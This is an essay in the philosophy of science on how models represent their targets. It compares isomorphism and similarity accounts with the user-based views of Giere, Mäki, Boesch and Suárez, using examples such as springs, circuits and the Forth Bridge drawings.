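Suppose an engineer writes y″ + 4y = 0 on a blackboard to predict the circuit's behavior. The equation's structure matches the spring's as well as the circuit's, so the match alone doesn't make the equation about the circuit in particular. At most, the match makes it represent both, along with everything else that oscillates at this rate. Now suppose the engineer has misread the label on the capacitor, and its real capacitance is 0.5 farads. The circuit's period is then about 6.28 seconds, twice what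 the engineer predicts, so the equation doesn't match the circuit, though it still matches the spring. On the bare isomorphism account, the engineer has an exact model of a spring that may be in another building and no model of the circuit. It is more natural to say that the engineer has an inaccurate model of the circuit.

Adding detail does not settle whether the model represents the spring or the circuit. Friction adds a term b x′ to the spring's equation, and resistance adds a matching term R q′ to the circuit's. Writing q instead of y and insisting that q means charge does not settle it either, because nothing in the kind of structure that isomorphism compares distinguishes charges from positions. The letter q stands for charge because physicists use it that way.

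### Replies from French and Bartels

Most participants in the debate accept that isomorphism is not sufficient for representation, but French questions this. He thinks that intention matters in examples from art mainly because it helps to decide whether something is a work of art, and he argues that science is different. Suppose the wind and the sea carve the Lorentz transformations (the equations that relate the measurements of observers in relative motion) into a beach. French doubts that we would deny that the marks represent relativistic phenomena merely because nobody intended them to. A theory is not a particular set of marks. The ink in Einstein's 1905 manuscript is no more the theory of relativity than the grooves in the sand are, so it should not matter how the marks came about.

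Chakravartty is not sure how many people share this intuition, and suspects that those who do are relying on an earlier human decision to use marks of these shapes to represent relativistic phenomena. He asks what makes the grooves about those phenomena if people do not. Even if a theory is an abstract structure that exists apart from any marks, several kinds of system may share that structure equally, as the spring and the circuit do, and French's argument does not explain how the theory comes to be about one of them.

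Bartels (2006), in *Defending the structural concept of representation*, offers a more promising answer by separating a representation's content from its target. A homomorphism determines only what a model could represent, which Bartels calls potential representation. A further mechanism, either intentional or causal, picks out the actual target. The equation on the blackboard has both the spring and the circuit as potential targets, and the engineer's intention selects the circuit. When the capacitor turns out to be the wrong size, the target is still the circuit, although the content now fits only the spring. This handles mistargeting well, because the man who resembles the Pope is at most a potential target of the painting.

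An account of representation that leaves out users would have to rely on causal mechanisms. Photographs are the obvious example, since light from an object produces its image. Chakravartty thinks that even photographs represent only because of what people intend cameras to do. He allows that causation may be enough for representation in some animals, such as those whose bodies respond to the earth's magnetic field when they migrate, but he thinks scientific models are too different for these cases to help. A causal link also doesn't settle which similarities between a model and its target are relevant, while users' intentions can.

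### Whether matching is necessary

A match might still be necessary for representation. Suárez's argument against this begins with a dilemma. If every property counts, everything is similar to everything else, so similarity is necessary only in the trivial sense that any two things are similar, whether or not one represents the other. If only relevant properties count, someone has to say which ones are relevant, and it would be circular to answer that they are the respects in which the model represents the target.

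A similarity theorist can escape the circle by using the research question to determine what is relevant. Anyone who wants to know how long a spring takes to bounce knows before choosing a model that the spring's period matters and its colour does not. This seems to me more a matter of ordinary practice than of theory, and it again gives users' purposes a role.

Suárez also offers counterexamples, such as Picasso's *Guernica*, which represents the pain of the town's inhabitants and the threat of fascism in Europe. It is hard to imagine a one-to-one pairing between the canvas and either of these. French replies with Budd's account of pictures, on which viewers ignore many details and see a shared structure only at a certain level of detail. A few loops in a Picasso drawing can match a girl's hair in this way. The reply works well for the figures in *Guernica*, but less obviously for the threat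 of fascism, which has no visual appearance.

Chakravartty accepts that people can make one thing stand for another without any relevant similarity. His colleagues in Toronto could put a postcard of a Gaudí building on his chair at a meeting and let it represent him. But he thinks models, diagrams and simulations are different, because scientists use them to reach conclusions about their targets. Without some similarity, their success would be a kind of miracle. Even a model that scientists use only for its predictions must share some values with its target, or they would not adopt it.

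This argument is strong for successful models but weaker for representation in general, because it starts from success, and a model can represent its target and still fail. Chakravartty sees this difficulty. He leaves open whether the theory that explained disease by an imbalance of bodily fluids was a grossly false scientific representation, or whether scientists discovered that it had never represented anything. Calling it a misrepresentation of disease seems better, because that explains what the theory's critics were criticising. But it is also hard to find a model that scientists took seriously and that had nothing relevant in common with its target, so Suárez's argument does not rule out some minimal similarity either.

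### Whether the two kinds of account conflict

The logical argument, mistargeting, and the spring and circuit together refute the view that a match alone makes something a representation. A match could still be one condition among several, or be what makes a model accurate. Chakravartty is puzzled that critics argue that a match is insufficient, because most defenders of similarity and isomorphism assume that somebody intends the model to be about something.

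Frigg has replied that "merely tacking on intentions as a further condition is question begging". He thinks that saying a model represents a target because a scientist intends it to just restates the problem. Chakravartty answers that nobody adds intentions to explain everything about representation. On his view, intentions explain what makes a model about its target, while the match between the two explains what people can learn from the model.

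He concludes that the two kinds of account address different questions. Accounts based on similarity or isomorphism describe the things that carry knowledge, such as models and diagrams, while accounts based on use describe what scientists do with them. He compares this with describing an object's mass either as a number of units or as a tendency to accelerate by a certain amount under a given force, which are two descriptions of the same property.

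The comparison is helpful, but it understates the disagreement. The engineer's equation is about the circuit because of how the engineer uses it, so use helps determine what the model represents as well as what people do with it afterwards. This is compatible with structuralism, and several structuralists accept it.

### Structuralists who admit users

The main principle of van Fraassen's *Scientific Representation* (2008), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nothing is a representation except in the sense that people have "used, made, or taken" it to represent things in a certain way. Otávio Bueno and Steven French give structure a larger role in *How Theories Represent* (2011). They develop the account based on partial structures and partial mappings, and argue that it can meet recent objections and cover art as well as science. But they agree that representation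 also depends on "pragmatic" factors concerning how people use a model.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines these ideas in one formula. A model represents a target if and only if someone uses it to do so by proposing the hypothesis that the two have isomorphic structures. Representation has a direction because the hypothesis goes from model to target. The hypothesis can be false, so a model can misrepresent its target. For example, the engineer with the wrong capacitor has proposed a false hypothesis about the circuit and none about the spring. Models of the ether remain a problem because it is unclear how anyone could propose an isomorphism with something that does not exist.

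On this formula, however, the user's proposal, not isomorphism, makes something a representation. Whether the isomorphism really holds determines only whether the model is accurate. Ghins's structuralist position in *The structural view of representation* fits this distinction. He holds that people represent a target, in a particular context, by giving a model some of the target's structure. This transfer is necessary but not sufficient for the representation to succeed.

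### How a physical target can have a structure

Structuralists face another difficulty even if they let users help settle what a model represents. An isomorphism holds only between mathematical structures, and a bridge is a physical object. Structuralists usually respond that a bridge *has* a structure, but Suárez points out that it has more than one. For example, a square frame with one diagonal brace has a structure whose objects are its five beams, including the brace, and whose relation is that two beams meet. It also has a structure whose objects are its four corners and whose relation is that a beam joins two of them. Five objects can't be paired one-to-one with four, so a model isomorphic to one structure is not isomorphic to the other. Which one counts as the frame's structure depends on how someone describes the frame.

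A more general version of the problem goes back to a 1928 objection by the mathematician Max Newman. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, then any three objects can have the structure of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 ordered by size. Three teacups can have it, for example, because we can always list pairs of teacups that match the pairs for "greater than". So if we say only that a target has a certain structure, we say little more than how many objects it contains. A structuralist can avoid this by allowing only some relations, such as "heavier than", but then has to explain why those relations count and others don't.

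Patrick Suppes proposed that theories match *data models*, which are measurements that scientists have cleaned and put into mathematical form. A data model is a structure, so a theoretical model can be isomorphic to it. But scientists want to represent springs and planets, not just their records of them. In his 2008 book, van Fraassen answers this objection from the standpoint of the person using the data.

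Suppose some students film a weight on a spring, plot its position against time, and find that the curve from their equation fits the plot. A critic objects that they have only matched one abstract object with another, and asks whether the equation fits the spring's motion. On van Fraassen's view, there is no practical difference between fitting the plot and fitting the motion for the students in this situation, because they are using the plot to represent the motion. If they said that their equation fits the plot but that they had no opinion on whether it fits the motion, they would no longer be using the plot that way.

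Other people can still doubt the accuracy of the students' plot. The camera may have run slow, and the students' teacher can film the spring again and compare the results. But the teacher would then be using the new data to represent the spring. Van Fraassen's answer therefore does little to help a structuralist who wants to leave users out, because the claim that a model matches the data and the claim that it matches the target are equivalent only for someone who already uses the data to represent the target.

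## Giere: scientists use models to represent, for a purpose

Like van Fraassen, Ronald Giere made representation depend on users, but he started from similarity and reached this view in stages. In 1988 he connected models to the world through *theoretical hypotheses*, claims that some real system is "similar to a designated model in indicated respects and degrees" (quoted in Toon 2012, *Similarity and Scientific Representation*). One of his examples compares the earth and the moon to two Newtonian particles. Scientists have to formulate such a hypothesis, but it does not mention them. Callender and Cohen cite a 1992 work in which Giere already lets scientists' intentions determine the relevant respects and degrees of similarity.

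By 2004 the scientists had a place in the relation itself, which Giere writes as

S uses X to represent W for purposes P.

S is whoever does the representing, whether one scientist, a research group or a larger community. X is what they use, which can be a graph, a photograph or a word, although Giere thinks models are the main tools. W is an aspect of the real world, and P is whatever the scientists want to achieve. *An Agent-Based Conception of Models and Scientific Representation* (Giere 2008, published in a journal in 2010) adds intention to the formula, so that agents intend to use the model in this way. This mostly makes explicit what "uses to represent" had implied, but agents now also specify which similarities they intend.

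Giere says that the scientist represents and the model does not. His immediate reason is that similarities are everywhere, while most things represent nothing. He also thinks philosophers of science should start with the people who use language, whereas they used to start with language and its relation to the world and leave its users until last. He cites work that treats natural languages as cultural achievements, which people learn by joining a culture, and he likewise treats scientific representation as something people do.

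### Principles, conditions, models and hypotheses

Newton's three laws of motion relate force and mass to position, velocity and acceleration. Giere calls them *principles*, and thinks that they make no claim about the world by themselves, because they do not specify what counts as a force or where to look for one. If they describe anything, they describe a very abstract object that has exactly the features they mention, so they are trivially true of it. Scientists use them as templates. A physicist who adds a *specific condition*, such as the restoring force F = −kx, gets a *model*, here the simple harmonic oscillator. A *hypothesis* is the claim that a particular spring fits the model, and a *generalisation* extends the claim to a whole class of springs.

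Giere intends this scheme for mature sciences with recognised principles. In other sciences, scientists often build models from the principles of several fields, or from none. Even in physics, scientists seldom deduce a model from principles, because building one usually involves approximations and simplifications.

The scheme lets Giere handle laws that have exceptions. Hooke's law, F = −kx, is false as a statement about all springs, since a spring stretched too far stops obeying it. Philosophers sometimes protect such laws by adding "other things being equal", but the law may then amount to the claim that it holds except where it does not. Giere keeps the simple equation, which is true of the model, and puts the exceptions into the claims about which real springs the model applies to and how closely.

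It also limits what scientists can claim to have discovered. Physicists can describe gravity as a force that the earth exerts on the moon from a distance, or as the action of the earth's gravitational field on the moon. Both sets of principles yield exactly the same models, so no measurement could favour one over the other. Giere concludes that whether there are really fields as well as forces is not a legitimate scientific question. He has no such reservations about the double helix. Nobody could observe it directly in 1953, but chemical analysis and Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs supported the claim that DNA closely resembles Watson and Crick's model.

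### Designated similarity and degree of fit

On Giere's account, scientists apply a model by picking out some of its features and claiming that these are similar to features of a chosen real system. They also need a reasonable idea of how close a fit to expect, though they may indicate it only loosely. Watson picked out the structure of his model, not its materials. The angles between the pieces were somewhat adjustable, so he could have improved the fit when better measurements came in.

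With a spring, the designated feature can be a single number. Suppose a physics teacher hangs a weight of 0.5 kilograms from a spring with a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre. The model gives a period of

T = 2π√(m/k) = 2π√(0.5/50) = 2π × 0.1 ≈ 0.628 seconds.

The class times the bounces and gets 0.64 seconds, about 1.9 per cent longer than the model predicts. If the teacher only wants to show that stiffer springs bounce faster, an error of up to 5 per cent may not matter, and the model fits. A colleague wants to use the bounces to time another experiment and can tolerate an error of only 1 per cent. For that purpose the model does not fit, even though the spring, the model and the measurement are the same.

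The colleague can build a better model by changing one specific condition, the first model's assumption that the spring has no mass. A real spring slows the weight approximately as much as adding a third of the spring's mass to the load would. With a 56-gram spring, the mass in the formula rises to about 0.519 kilograms and the calculated period to 0.640 seconds. Both models use the same Newtonian principles.

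Nobody in this example needs a general measure of how similar the model is to the spring, like those Tversky and Weisberg proposed. Giere thinks that the lack of an objective measure does not make claims about the world less objective. This seems right for the spring, since the teacher and the colleague can agree on the period and the size of the error even though they have different tolerances.

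Giere is less clear about what follows if a specified similarity does not exist. He writes that the existence of the specified similarities is what makes it possible to use the model to represent the system in this way. On a strict reading, the colleague's first model does not represent the spring's period at all, and Giere's account would have the old difficulty with misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him more generously. The scientist only has to propose the similarity, as in the encyclopedia's formula for isomorphism, and whether it holds affects only the model's accuracy. This seems to describe the colleague's first model better.

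### Several models of the same thing

Giere takes an example about water from Margaret Morrison and Paul Teller. Scientists model water in a pipe as a continuous fluid, but they model water as a collection of molecules when they study diffusion or Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid). Giere sees no conflict, even though water can't be both, because the scientists are only saying that they use each model for a different purpose. In his view, they aren't committed to saying that what water is depends on what someone wants to know.

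That alone would not show that the facts are independent of the purposes, but Giere has a stronger reason, which is an asymmetry between the models. Someone who starts from molecules can explain, in principle, why a large body of water behaves so much like a continuous fluid. But nobody can use the principles of continuous fluids to build a model of Brownian motion. So the world is such that a molecular model exists, in principle, for everything water does, and Giere thinks this is as close as we can come to saying what water really is. The argument relies heavily on "in principle", since he admits that we do not know how to construct molecular models of large-scale fluids and perhaps never will.

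In the water and spring examples, purposes affect which model people choose and how closely it must fit, but they do not seem to determine the target. Both groups of scientists are studying water, and the teacher and the colleague are studying the same spring. The model is about this spring because someone has designated the spring as its target, so the user (S) does more than the purpose (P) to settle what the model represents.

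### Whether stating a similarity is enough

Toon calls accounts like Giere's *derivative*, because they explain how models represent by appealing to another kind of representation, such as people's thoughts or statements. He doesn't object to this, but he thinks it leaves out most of the explanation, since a philosopher still has to say what a scientist must do to use a model to represent something. As Toon reconstructs it, Giere's answer is that the scientist exploits similarities between the model and its target, for some purpose, by forming hypotheses that specify those similarities.

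In Toon's counterexample, a customer in a car showroom has inspected car A and becomes curious about car B. The salesperson says there is no need to inspect it, because both cars came off the same production line. The customer concludes that car B is similar to car A in engine size, fuel consumption, top speed and so on. The customer has formed a hypothesis that specifies similarities, in order to learn about car B, but car A does not represent car B. The customer has only compared the cars, and neither denotes the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about laptops. The manufacturer's engineers make its laptops alike in specified respects, but no laptop represents the others.

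Giere replied, in correspondence with Toon, that his account is itself an idealised model of scientific practice and that it may be impossible to give necessary and sufficient conditions for representation. Toon answers, reasonably, that even an idealised account should be able to distinguish representing from ordinary comparing. A defender of Giere could also question the example. If the customer took car A round a sharp bend to find out how car B would corner, that would be much closer to what the shipbuilder does in the towing tank, and car A might then be standing in for car B.

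Requiring the model to denote its target would exclude the original showroom case, but Toon thinks that this is not enough either. Suppose people use a child's building blocks to show how many molecules take part in a chemical reaction, and one block stands for methane. Someone points out that this block is a tetrahedron, the shape formed by the bonds in a methane molecule. The block now denotes methane and someone has stated a relevant similarity, yet everyone can go on using the block only as a counter. It becomes a model of the molecule only when people interpret it differently, for instance by taking its corners to stand for hydrogen atoms and its shape to stand for the molecule's shape, while ignoring its colour.

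A defender of Giere could answer by putting more weight on his word "exploiting". A student who used the block to work out that the angle between two of methane's bonds is about 109.5 degrees would be exploiting the similarity, while the people who only remark on it would not. This answer keeps the formula, but anyone who gives it has to accept Toon's main point, that writing down hypotheses is not what turns an object into a model. Toon thinks hypotheses are still useful, because scientists use them to guide how they choose or build a model and to state how accurate they take it to be.

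Toon also finds a tension with Giere's wider aims. Giere hoped to avoid old puzzles about how theoretical terms refer to things by talking about similar models instead of true statements. But hypotheses are statements, so if Watson represents DNA by stating a similarity in "bonding angles", his success depends on whether that term refers to anything. Giere accepts that someone can always describe the test of the spring as a test of whether a statement about its period is true. He thinks his own description is better overall but does not claim to have an argument that rules out the other.

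### What is left for similarity to do

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Giere's later account explains representation entirely by agents and their intentions. Giere says similarity is probably not the only way scientists use models to represent. If there are other ways, representation can't consist in similarity. Similarity could still set a standard of accuracy or define a style of representation. For example, scientists who claim a similarity in causes would be representing in a different style from those who claim a similarity in structure.

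Giere could accept most of this, because he denies that similarity by itself makes anything a representation. He uses similarity to explain how scientists are able to use models, and it still seems necessary for that. The teacher can't learn the spring's period from the model just by intending to represent the spring. The criticism is more damaging if we want to know what representation is, since "S uses X to represent W" contains the word that needs explaining. Callender and Cohen suggest that the users' stipulation is what makes a model represent its target. Toon points out that users could be stipulating either "let this represent that" or "these two are alike in the following ways", and that Giere's hypotheses are of the second kind.

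Another objection in the encyclopedia is that similarity may not account for idealisations that help scientists. A spring without mass is unlike any real spring, so on a similarity view the missing mass looks like a flaw in the model, although it keeps the formula simple. Designation removes part of the difficulty, because the teacher claims a similarity in period but not in the mass of the spring, so the missing mass does not make the hypothesis false. This shows that the idealisation is harmless but does not explain why it is useful.

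### Abstract models and missing targets

Giere says that the teacher's model is an abstract object. Abstract objects are not located in space or time, so it is hard to see how the weight in the model could have a mass of 0.5 kilograms or take 0.628 seconds to bounce, as it supposedly does, or how the model could share either property with a real spring.

Giere (2008), in *Why Scientific Models are not Works of Fiction*, says that theoretical models and works of fiction are both creations of the human imagination but differ in what people use them for. Toon replies that this explains little, because fictional things are just as puzzling. Giere's 2004 comparison with a planned trip to the supermarket seems more helpful. The plan is also an abstract object, and nobody finds it mysterious. A plan with four stops burns no petrol, but people can easily check whether the actual trip had four stops.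 The teacher can likewise compare the period specified in the model with the one the class measured. The problem with this answer is that "similar" starts to look like another way of saying that a description is roughly true, the alternative Giere could not rule out.

Physical models avoid the problem, because a tin model and a DNA molecule can both have a shape. In 1985 Giere treated Watson's construction as a way to define an abstract model, which in turn represented the molecule. Toon instead adopts Giere's later view that scientists use physical models to represent the world directly.

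Models without targets are as hard to fit in here as they were with isomorphism, because W has to be an aspect of the real world. Toon thinks that ether models are still representations, since they represent the ether as being at rest, for example. But he notes that Giere can leave these cases to some other account, because Giere describes only one way of representing. The supermarket plan suggests another answer, because Giere still calls the plan a model even if an emergency prevents the trip and the plan never applies to anything. This answer suits models of ships that nobody builds, but it suits ether models less well, because the physicists who built them believed that they were representing something real. Giere's formula still covers ether models as models of how light travels.

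### Audience, commentary and the act of representing

Mäki (2009), in *Models and truth*, extends Giere's formula in ways that help with several of these objections. On this account, an agent uses a model as a representative of a target for a purpose, and also addresses an audience, describes the model and supplies a *commentary*. The commentary identifies which parts of the model matter and what they are supposed to resemble. Mäki thinks the commentary is indispensable because model objects are "mute and passive", so someone has to provide this information.

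Mäki's main example in *Models and the locus of their truth* is an economic model that Johann Heinrich von Thünen published in 1826. Von Thünen asked readers to imagine a large town in the middle of a perfectly even, fertile plain, with no navigable river, no other towns and no contact with the outside world. Farming would then form rings around the town, with milk and vegetables produced close by because they spoil quickly, and livestock raised on the outermost ring because animals can walk to market. Von Thünen knew that real farmland rarely looks like this. He explained in his commentary that the imaginary assumptions allowed him to establish the operation of one factor that in reality always acts together with others. For Mäki, that factor is distance, which affects land use through the cost of transport. Comparing this mechanism in the model with the same mechanism in the world therefore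 matters much more than comparing the rings. Idealisations can be useful in this way because each false assumption removes some other influence on land use.

The rings look more like ripples from a pebble dropped in a pond than like actual farmland, but nobody takes the model to represent a pond. Mäki therefore separates being a representative of something from resembling it. A model can represent its target without resembling it, as long as a genuine question of resemblance can arise. The question is genuine if resemblance is achievable and concerns respects that matter for the purpose. This removes the doubt about Giere's remark on existing similarities, because the colleague's first model raises a genuine question about the spring's period, even though the answer is disappointing.

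Commentary also supplies much of the interpretation that Toon found missing from the methane block, since it can specify that the shape matters and the colour does not. The audience seems less essential, because someone can work out the period of a spring alone in a notebook. Scientists do build models to inform and persuade one another, and their readers' expectations affect how close a resemblance they look for. Mäki replies that even modellers who work in private anticipate how others will respond. This is often true, but it hardly seems necessary for representing a spring.

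Neither Giere nor Mäki says much about what kind of action representing is. Boesch (2017), in *The Means-End Account of Scientific, Representational Actions*, addresses this question using Elizabeth Anscombe's philosophy of action. On her view, a person who acts intentionally can usually give a series of answers to the question "Why are you doing that?", each describing the action in terms of a further end. Boesch sets three conditions for a scientific, representational action. The last description in the series must be a scientific aim, such as explaining or predicting something. An earlier description must mention working with a model, distinct from the target, as a means to that aim. And scientific practice must license using this means for this end.

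The teacher's colleague appears to meet all three of Boesch's conditions. The colleague can explain that they are dividing 0.5 by 50 to find the period of the oscillator in the model, and that they want the period in order to predict how the real weight will move. Physicists accept that as a way of making such predictions. Toon's customer fails the first condition because buying a car is not a scientific aim, not because the customer was merely comparing the cars. Someone who reads a road map on the way home has no scientific aim either, yet the map still represents the roads. The conditions are more informative about a safety engineer who crashes one car to find out how others of the same make will behave. The engineer has a scientific aim and uses one car to learn about the others, and crash testing is an accepted way of doing this. The engineer could therefore, on Boesch's conditions,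 be using the one car to represent the others.

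## Suárez: representation as direction and capacity for inference

The engineer who crashes one car to learn about others has a car that supports conclusions about them, and also intends to use it that way. Mauricio Suárez's account of representation asks for something like each of these. In 2004 Suárez proposed that a model A represents a target B only if

1. "the representational force of A points towards B", and
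2. A "allows competent and informed agents to draw specific inferences regarding B".

Twenty years later, Suárez defended almost the same conditions at book length in *Inference and Representation*. According to Hudson's (2024) review, also titled *Inference and Representation*, the conditions are that the model's force "points toward" the target and that the model has a "specific inferential capacity" toward it. Suárez also sums up each condition in a slogan. The one for inferential capacity is "nothing represents unless it has the capacity to license some surrogative inferences", as quoted by Delgado-Garza (2024) in *Representation Without Metaphysics*.

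Suárez treats both conditions as necessary for scientific representation, but he does not claim that meeting both is enough. He thinks that in each case some stronger condition, such as similarity or isomorphism, will usually hold as well, and that no single further condition holds in every case.

### Representational force

A model's representational force is its capacity to lead a competent and informed user to consider its target. The spiral staircase has a double force for someone who knows both of its uses, because seeing it makes them think of springs and of DNA. Suárez holds that people's intended uses at least partly fix and maintain this force, and that an object without any such use has none. He leaves open how many people it takes to give a model its force, and how their community has to be organised.

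Force is easy to create. If someone announces that "Nixon" will now name the current president of the United States, the name's force points to that person. People can make a drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge an emblem of Edinburgh in much the same way. But nobody can learn about the president by studying the name, or about the city's streets by measuring the drawing. Force is enough for a name, so Suárez needs his second condition, capacity for inference, to separate models from names.

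The definition of force has the same gap as Giere's formula, because the phrase "intended representational uses" already contains the idea of representing. Suárez can accept this because he is not trying to define representation in other terms. Astobiza (2025), in *Neural representations*, thinks the gap leaves the account incomplete. Following Callender and Cohen, Astobiza argues that a model's force consists in the directedness of its users' thoughts, which Suárez does not explain. That is true, but Suárez set out to explain modelling. How thoughts come to be about things seems a separate problem that a theory of modelling can reasonably postpone.

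### Pens, paper and ships

Suárez illustrates the second condition with his writing materials, letting a sheet of paper stand for the sea and two pens for ships. If someone slides the pens across the paper, the pens' paths may cross, and the pens collide if they reach the crossing at the same moment. A user can infer that the ships' courses may also cross and that the ships may collide. Suárez stipulated only what the paper and pens stand for, so the user reaches this conclusion by thinking about how pens move on paper.

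Now suppose the pens stand for the sea and the paper stands for the ships. This is just as easy to stipulate, and the force points to the same target as before. But one sheet of paper now stands for both ships, so no movement of the pens corresponds to one ship approaching the other. If the pens bump, that represents two parts of the sea meeting, and nobody can infer from it that the ships might crash. Suárez says the second arrangement seems unnatural because it is less informative.

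Suárez calls a representation "objective" if it is informative about its target in this way, whether or not it is accurate. The inferences also have to be "specific", meaning that people could not draw them equally well from any arbitrarily chosen sign. This must mean that some objects would not do, rather than that only one would, since two cups on a tray would serve as well as the pens. The requirement also excludes conclusions that follow merely from a sign's naming something, because any sign would support them.

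A structuralist could use this example to support their own view. The pens on the paper and the ships on the sea both consist of two separate things moving over one surface, and reversing the roles destroys the match. Suárez can answer that the shared arrangement is only the means of this representation, and that other models work by other means. This is consistent with what he says about means and constituents, but the example does not show what, besides a match, could make one arrangement more informative than another.

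### How far the second condition depends on users

Representational force requires users, but inferential capacity, according to Suárez in 2004, "in no way depends on an agent's existence or activity". The model must have an internal structure that would let informed people draw inferences about the target, but nobody has to draw them. Suárez differs here from R. I. G. Hughes, whose account requires someone to carry out the reasoning.

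This helps explain how a model can represent something even when its users lack skill or information. An equation for a quantum measurement still represents the measurement when a poorly trained student can't apply it. Suárez also mentions Einstein, who assumed that the universe was static and so added a "cosmological constant" to the equations of general relativity. Suárez says that the original equations represented the universe all along, even while Einstein believed that they did not. Similarly, viewers need to know a good deal about the period to draw conclusions from Velázquez's portrait about the Pope's character and the Church as an institution, but other viewers can still recognise that the canvas represents someone.

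But users must still matter to the second condition. Suárez says in the same paper that the skill it requires depends on the inquiry's aim and context. A pair of parallel lines on an engineering drawing supports a conclusion about a steel tube only because engineers read such lines that way. In 2015 Suárez went further and said that force and inferential capacity both belong to activities within a practice that has norms, and that neither is a property of the objects themselves. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that capacity "in no way depends" on anyone. The most plausible reading is that somebody must have established rules for reasoning with the model, but nobody needs to have used them to reach any particular conclusion.

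The two conditions also influence each other. Suárez describes a case in which studying one model's inferential capacity gave another model its force. Physicists worked out what they could infer from a general equation for a quantum particle that interacts randomly with its surroundings. This led them to a simpler equation, which they then accepted as representing a measurement.

### Two kinds of rule in the Forth Bridge drawings

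In December 1879 the railway bridge over the Tay collapsed and took a train down with it. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had also planned a suspension bridge for the Forth. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker, the engineers who took over the Forth project, had to show that their bridge would survive the strongest winds imaginable, and the Board of Trade required it to withstand 56 pounds of wind pressure per square foot. Baker chose a cantilever design, in which arms extend from the piers. The load stretches the upper part of each arm and compresses the lower part. Baker made the stretched parts open lattices, which catch little wind, and the compressed parts tubes, which are hard to crush.

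Suárez tells this history because he thinks nobody can appreciate the force of the drawings without it. They pointed specifically to a bridge across the Forth that could withstand such winds. That bridge did not yet exist, and the builders were to construct it from the drawings.

The inferences engineers could draw from the drawings depended on two kinds of rule, which Suárez distinguished in 2015 and uses again in the 2024 book. *Vertical* rules govern reasoning about the model itself. *Horizontal* rules lead from results about the model to claims about the target. The names come from the layout of a diagram by Hughes. The principles of the cantilever are vertical rules when an engineer uses them to work out which members in the drawing would be stretched and which compressed. A horizontal rule then lets the engineer conclude that the corresponding steel girders will be stretched or compressed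 too.

A simple calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose a drawing shows a flat panel one inch high and two inches long, and the scale is one inch to ten feet. By the ordinary rule for rectangles, which is vertical, the area of the panel in the drawing is two square inches. The scale is a horizontal rule. It makes each square inch stand for 100 square feet, so the real panel will present 200 square feet to the wind. At the required pressure, the force on it will be

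56 × 200 = 11,200 pounds,

which is five tons of 2,240 pounds each. If the scale were one inch to twenty feet, the same two square inches would stand for 800 square feet, and the force would be 20 tons. The geometry is the same both times, and nothing about the shape of the panel settles which scale is right. Engineers choose the scale and usually write it on the sheet.

Much of what a reader needs to know is not on the sheet. Delgado-Garza remarks on the immense background knowledge needed to explain the Forth model as a representation of its target. Someone who had never heard of tension and compression could still use the scale to find the length of a girder, but could not tell why some girders are tubes and others are lattices.

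### Correct inferences and false conclusions

An engineer can follow both kinds of rule and still be wrong about the bridge. If the builders make the panel larger than the drawing shows, the force on it will be more than five tons, even though the engineer reasoned correctly. Suárez's own example is a photograph of himself waving a Union Jack at a parade for the Queen. A competent viewer might infer from it that he is British, which is false. The second condition requires inferences that meet the relevant standards of reasoning, which may be inductive or analogical as well as deductive, but the conclusions need not be true.

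Suárez introduces truth when he defines ways for a representation to succeed. A model *licenses* an inference if the rules for using it permit that inference. A representation is *true* if it licenses no inferences to false conclusions about its target. It is *complete* if it is true and also licenses inferences to all truths about the target. It is *empirically adequate* if it is complete with respect to everything observable or measurable about the target.

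A railway map that gets every connection right is true in Suárez's sense if users may infer only connections from it. It is not complete, or even empirically adequate, because passengers can't use it to find out how deep the stations are. Contessa, in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* (2007), doubts that any actual representation is complete. The physics teacher's model of the spring is not true if users take its result as exact, since the period it gives is slightly too short. Suárez would accept this, since he says most scientific representations are neither true nor accurate. But a representation is either true in his sense or not, so the definition cannot by itself explain why the colleague's second model, which allowed for the mass of the spring, was better than the first.

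None of these definitions mentions resemblance. A model could be as unlike its target as possible and still license only true conclusions.

The two conditions also answer the five arguments that Suárez had brought against similarity and isomorphism. They name no particular means of representation, so they allow for the variety of means used in science. The drawing's force points to the bridge, but this does not imply that it also points to the drawing itself or that the bridge's force points back to the drawing. Force also answers the problem of mistargeting, because the force of Velázquez's painting points to Innocent X, whoever else the painting resembles. A representation can be inaccurate because correct inferences from it can have false conclusions. Suárez requires no match, so he need not find one between *Guernica* and the threat of fascism. And since he does not claim that his conditions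 are sufficient, a case that meets them without being a representation would not refute him. This last answer is a little too easy, because any account becomes harder to refute when it claims less.

### Deflationism about truth and about representation

Suárez calls his account *deflationary*, after a group of theories of truth. Most theories of truth accept that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for other sentences. A substantive theory adds a property or relation that explains why people are right to call some sentences true. According to the correspondence theory, for example, true sentences correspond to facts, and according to the coherence theory they fit with a person's other beliefs. Deflationists think no such addition explains how we use the word "true".

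Suárez considers three kinds of deflationism about truth. Frank Ramsey is often credited with the view that calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it, in which case there is nothing to analyse. Crispin Wright allows that truth is a property we can describe with a few platitudes, such as that a statement can be justified without being true. But he thinks these platitudes are too abstract to explain how people use the word "true" in any particular subject. Paul Horwich also treats truth as a property, but he thinks our use of the word defines it, so it cannot explain that use.

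Suárez thinks his account of representation can be modelled on Ramsey, Horwich or Wright. In the Ramsey version, the two conditions are general remarks about a concept that has no analysis. In the Horwich version, they are norms of modelling, and nothing plays the role of a representation unless the people in some practice treat it as having both features. In the Wright version, the conditions are jointly sufficient as well as necessary, but the resulting definition is so abstract that it applies to nothing until people have some particular means of reasoning from model to target, such as a scale or a shared equation. Suárez can't hold all three versions at once, because they are incompatible on whether representation has a definition. The publisher describes Suárez's book as pluralist about means and minimalist about constituents, which sounds closest to the Wright version, although the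 conditions in the book are still only necessary.

All three versions deny that any property of the model, the target or the relation between them explains why people are right to treat the model as a representation. If representation were similarity, a whole scientific community could be mistaken about which of its models represent anything. On a deflationary account, one modeller can break the community's norms, for instance by choosing the wrong target, but a community that follows its own norms can't be wrong about what represents what. Those norms could still lead the whole community to false beliefs about the world, because Suárez excludes norms of accuracy from this claim.

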